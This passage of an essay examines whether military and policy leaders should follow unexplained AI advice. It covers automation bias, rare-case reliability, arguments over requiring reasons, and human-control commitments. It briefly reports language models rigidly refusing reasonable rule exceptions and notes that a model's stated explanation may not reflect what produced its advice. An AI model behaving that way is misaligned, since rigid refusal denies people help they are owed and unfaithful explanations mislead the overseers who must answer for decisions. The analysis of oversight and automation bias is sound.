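In one experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be no more accurate in those cases. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made no difference to how much people followed the advice. The assessments therefore made the advice more persuasive without helping people spot its errors. A planner who sees two AI systems agree could easily make the same mistake of treating agreement as a sign of accuracy.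 *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people can also scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, uses a related measure: how often people's final answers are right when they initially disagreed with the AI. This shows how well people use advice. To decide whom to believe, they also need to know how often the AI is right in those cases.

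Using the 73% to decide whom to follow also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In the example, the machine's option is better in 80 disagreements and the expert's in 30. If wrongly following the machine did more than 2.7 times as much harm as wrongly ignoring it, the expert's option would be the better choice on average.

### Why rare cases may be different

The machine's record in disagreements may be a poor guide to the cases people worry about most. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 cases are unprecedented crises. The machine and the expert disagree in six of them, and the machine is right in only two. In the other 104 disagreements it is right 78 times, or 75%. The overall figure is still 73%, even though the expert is right twice as often as the machine when they disagree in a crisis. But six cases are far too few to show that the expert is better in crises.

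We can expect such a difference for three reasons. A machine has fewer examples of rare events to learn from. A rival may deliberately create the kind of situation that the machine handles badly, as KataGo's attackers did. And the expert may know something about an unusual case that nobody thought to include in the machine's input.

Rarity also makes a warning less likely to be true, even when it comes from an accurate system. Suppose an attack is under way in one case in 1,000, and a warning system is right 95% of the time whether or not there is an attack. In 100,000 cases, the system gives 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. People often forget to allow for how rare an event is.

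In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. But the crew of the Vincennes also faced a rare, high-stakes decision, and they overruled a machine that was right. So a decision's rarity isn't enough reason to trust the person over the machine.

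Unprecedented cases also require an adviser to recognise when a rule no longer makes sense. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) asked 303 people and 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 whether to make exceptions to rules. In one case, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has set a limit of $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Most people (92%) would buy it, while the models nearly always refused. The fault seems correctable, since training OpenAI models on just 50 human explanations of such decisions made them more flexible, even in situations unlike those in the examples. But a military adviser that applied its instructions this rigidly could give bad advice in a situation that their writers had not foreseen.

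### The argument from reliability

Some people think that a good enough record justifies relying on a machine that nobody can explain. Their argument runs:

1. When two advisers disagree and their mistakes would be equally costly, we should follow the one more likely to be right.
2. A long record can show which one that is, even if nobody knows how either of them reaches its answers.
3. This machine has a better record than the expert on cases like the present one, including cases where they disagreed.
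4. So we should follow the machine, with or without an explanation.

Medicine supports the second premise, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. *Can AI Do Strategy?* gives the example of speech recognition, which improved as developers relied less on linguists' theories and more on data. According to the essay, organisations often require explanations for auditing and legitimacy rather than to improve decisions.

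The third premise is the easiest to attack, because it depends on what counts as a similar case. A blockade of an island may resemble earlier blockades in its geography but differ in that both sides have nuclear weapons. Defenders can fairly reply that if no record applies, the human expert's confidence has no more support than the machine's. But that doesn't justify following the machine. Since neither adviser has good evidence in such a case, there is reason to prefer a plan that does limited harm if it turns out to be wrong.

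Critics can also challenge the first premise by denying that "right" has a settled meaning in such decisions. DeVita argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* that grave decisions combine facts with judgements about what people owe one another. The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg think machines could learn these judgements. Their system for deciding who should receive a donated kidney would combine ethical rules with surveys, corrected for bias, of which features people consider morally relevant. DeVita considers the objection that such a system could predict human judgements well enough to make these decisions, and replies that moral knowledge comes from a social life that machines don't have.

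That reply is more persuasive as a point about authority than about accuracy, because even a system that perfectly predicted a committee's decisions wouldn't have the committee's right to make them. The reply doesn't show that the system's predictions would be wrong, and a hospital could test them.

### The argument for requiring reasons

Others hold that people should not take the gravest decisions on unexplained advice, however good the adviser's record. Their argument runs:

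1. Leaders who impose serious harm or risk on others owe them reasons that people can examine and dispute.
2. "The machine is usually right" is not enough, because nobody can dispute it using the facts of the case.
3. Someone has to answer for the decision, and people can properly answer only for considerations they were able to weigh.
4. A record gives the least support in unprecedented cases, which are often the gravest.
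5. So leaders should not take such decisions on a machine's advice unless they have reasons of their own that they can state and defend.

Defenders of reliability can reply that human decisions often fail this standard too. DeVita accepts that people frequently rationalise a choice after making it. A language model required to give reasons may only produce a convincing explanation that played no part in its advice. A leader can also answer for choosing and testing an adviser, as a president answers for relying on an intelligence agency. Refusing good advice can also harm people, and their families could ask for reasons too. In the example of 1,000 choices, an expert who always ignores the machine makes 50 more mistakes than one who always follows it, which means 50 more deaths if each mistake kills one person.

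The two sides disagree less than it seems if we separate the justification for a plan from the explanation of how the model found it. People affected by a decision mainly need the justification. If a model proposes an unfamiliar convoy route, planners can check the distances, the fuel and the enemy's positions, and then defend the route without knowing how the model found it. Their main disagreement is about plans whose only support is the model's track record.

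Gans illustrates such a plan with a thought experiment from an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Data, an android officer, takes command of a starship and makes decisions that risk people's lives without fully explaining them. A subordinate objects, and appreciates the strategy only after seeing the outcome. Gans suggests that Data could have avoided the conflict by explaining the plan.

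The good outcome doesn't prove that the subordinate was wrong to object. If the same plan had failed through bad luck, the objection would have looked wise, even though the crew would have had the same evidence when they received the order. The argument from reliability supports obedience only to the extent that the crew knew Data's record, and they had never served under Data before. In the middle of a battle there may be no time to explain, which is a good reason to obey an officer with a strong record, but lack of time is a poor excuse for not explaining a plan during months of preparation.

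Data can also answer questions afterwards and be punished for a reckless order, so the crew lose little accountability by waiting for his explanation. A language model can't be punished, and its later explanation may not describe what produced its advice, so the people who chose to follow that advice bear all of the responsibility.

In Gans's model, formal authority is most valuable to a strategist when few people would follow the advice willingly. Where a machine's advantage is easy to demonstrate, people will tend to accept its advice anyway, so giving it authority adds little. The temptation to give it authority is greatest when its advice doesn't convince people, which is often when the evidence that it is right is weakest.

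### What the rules on human control require

By late 2026, governments had made several commitments to keep people in control of military force. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and it covers weapon systems, not software that only recommends plans.

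By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding, but it covers advice from AI. Under a provision quoted by Kahn and colleagues, countries should train personnel to understand what military AI can and can't do and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A UN-backed group of government experts on autonomous weapons included similar wording in a May 2025 draft.

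Nuclear commitments are more specific. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. These are policies that later governments can change. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under an American defence law passed the following month, AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action.

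The word "informing" makes the 2022 commitments broader than Biden and Xi's. A president who launched missiles because of a machine's unreviewed analysis would still meet the Biden-Xi commitment, because a person made the decision. The 2022 wording would also require a person to be involved in producing that analysis. But none of these commitments sets a standard for how well the person must understand the advice or how much time they must have to consider it.

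The time available for decisions is already getting shorter. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used an AI system called Maven to get information to commanders in minutes, when this had previously taken hours or days. Kahn and colleagues also warn that an organisation's procedures may cause over-reliance if they require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

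To test whether human control works, armed forces could include some wrong recommendations in exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. They couldn't find this out just by checking that every recommendation was signed. In the example of 1,000 choices, an officer who signed everything would let through all 50 of the machine's mistakes, including the 30 that the expert would have got right.
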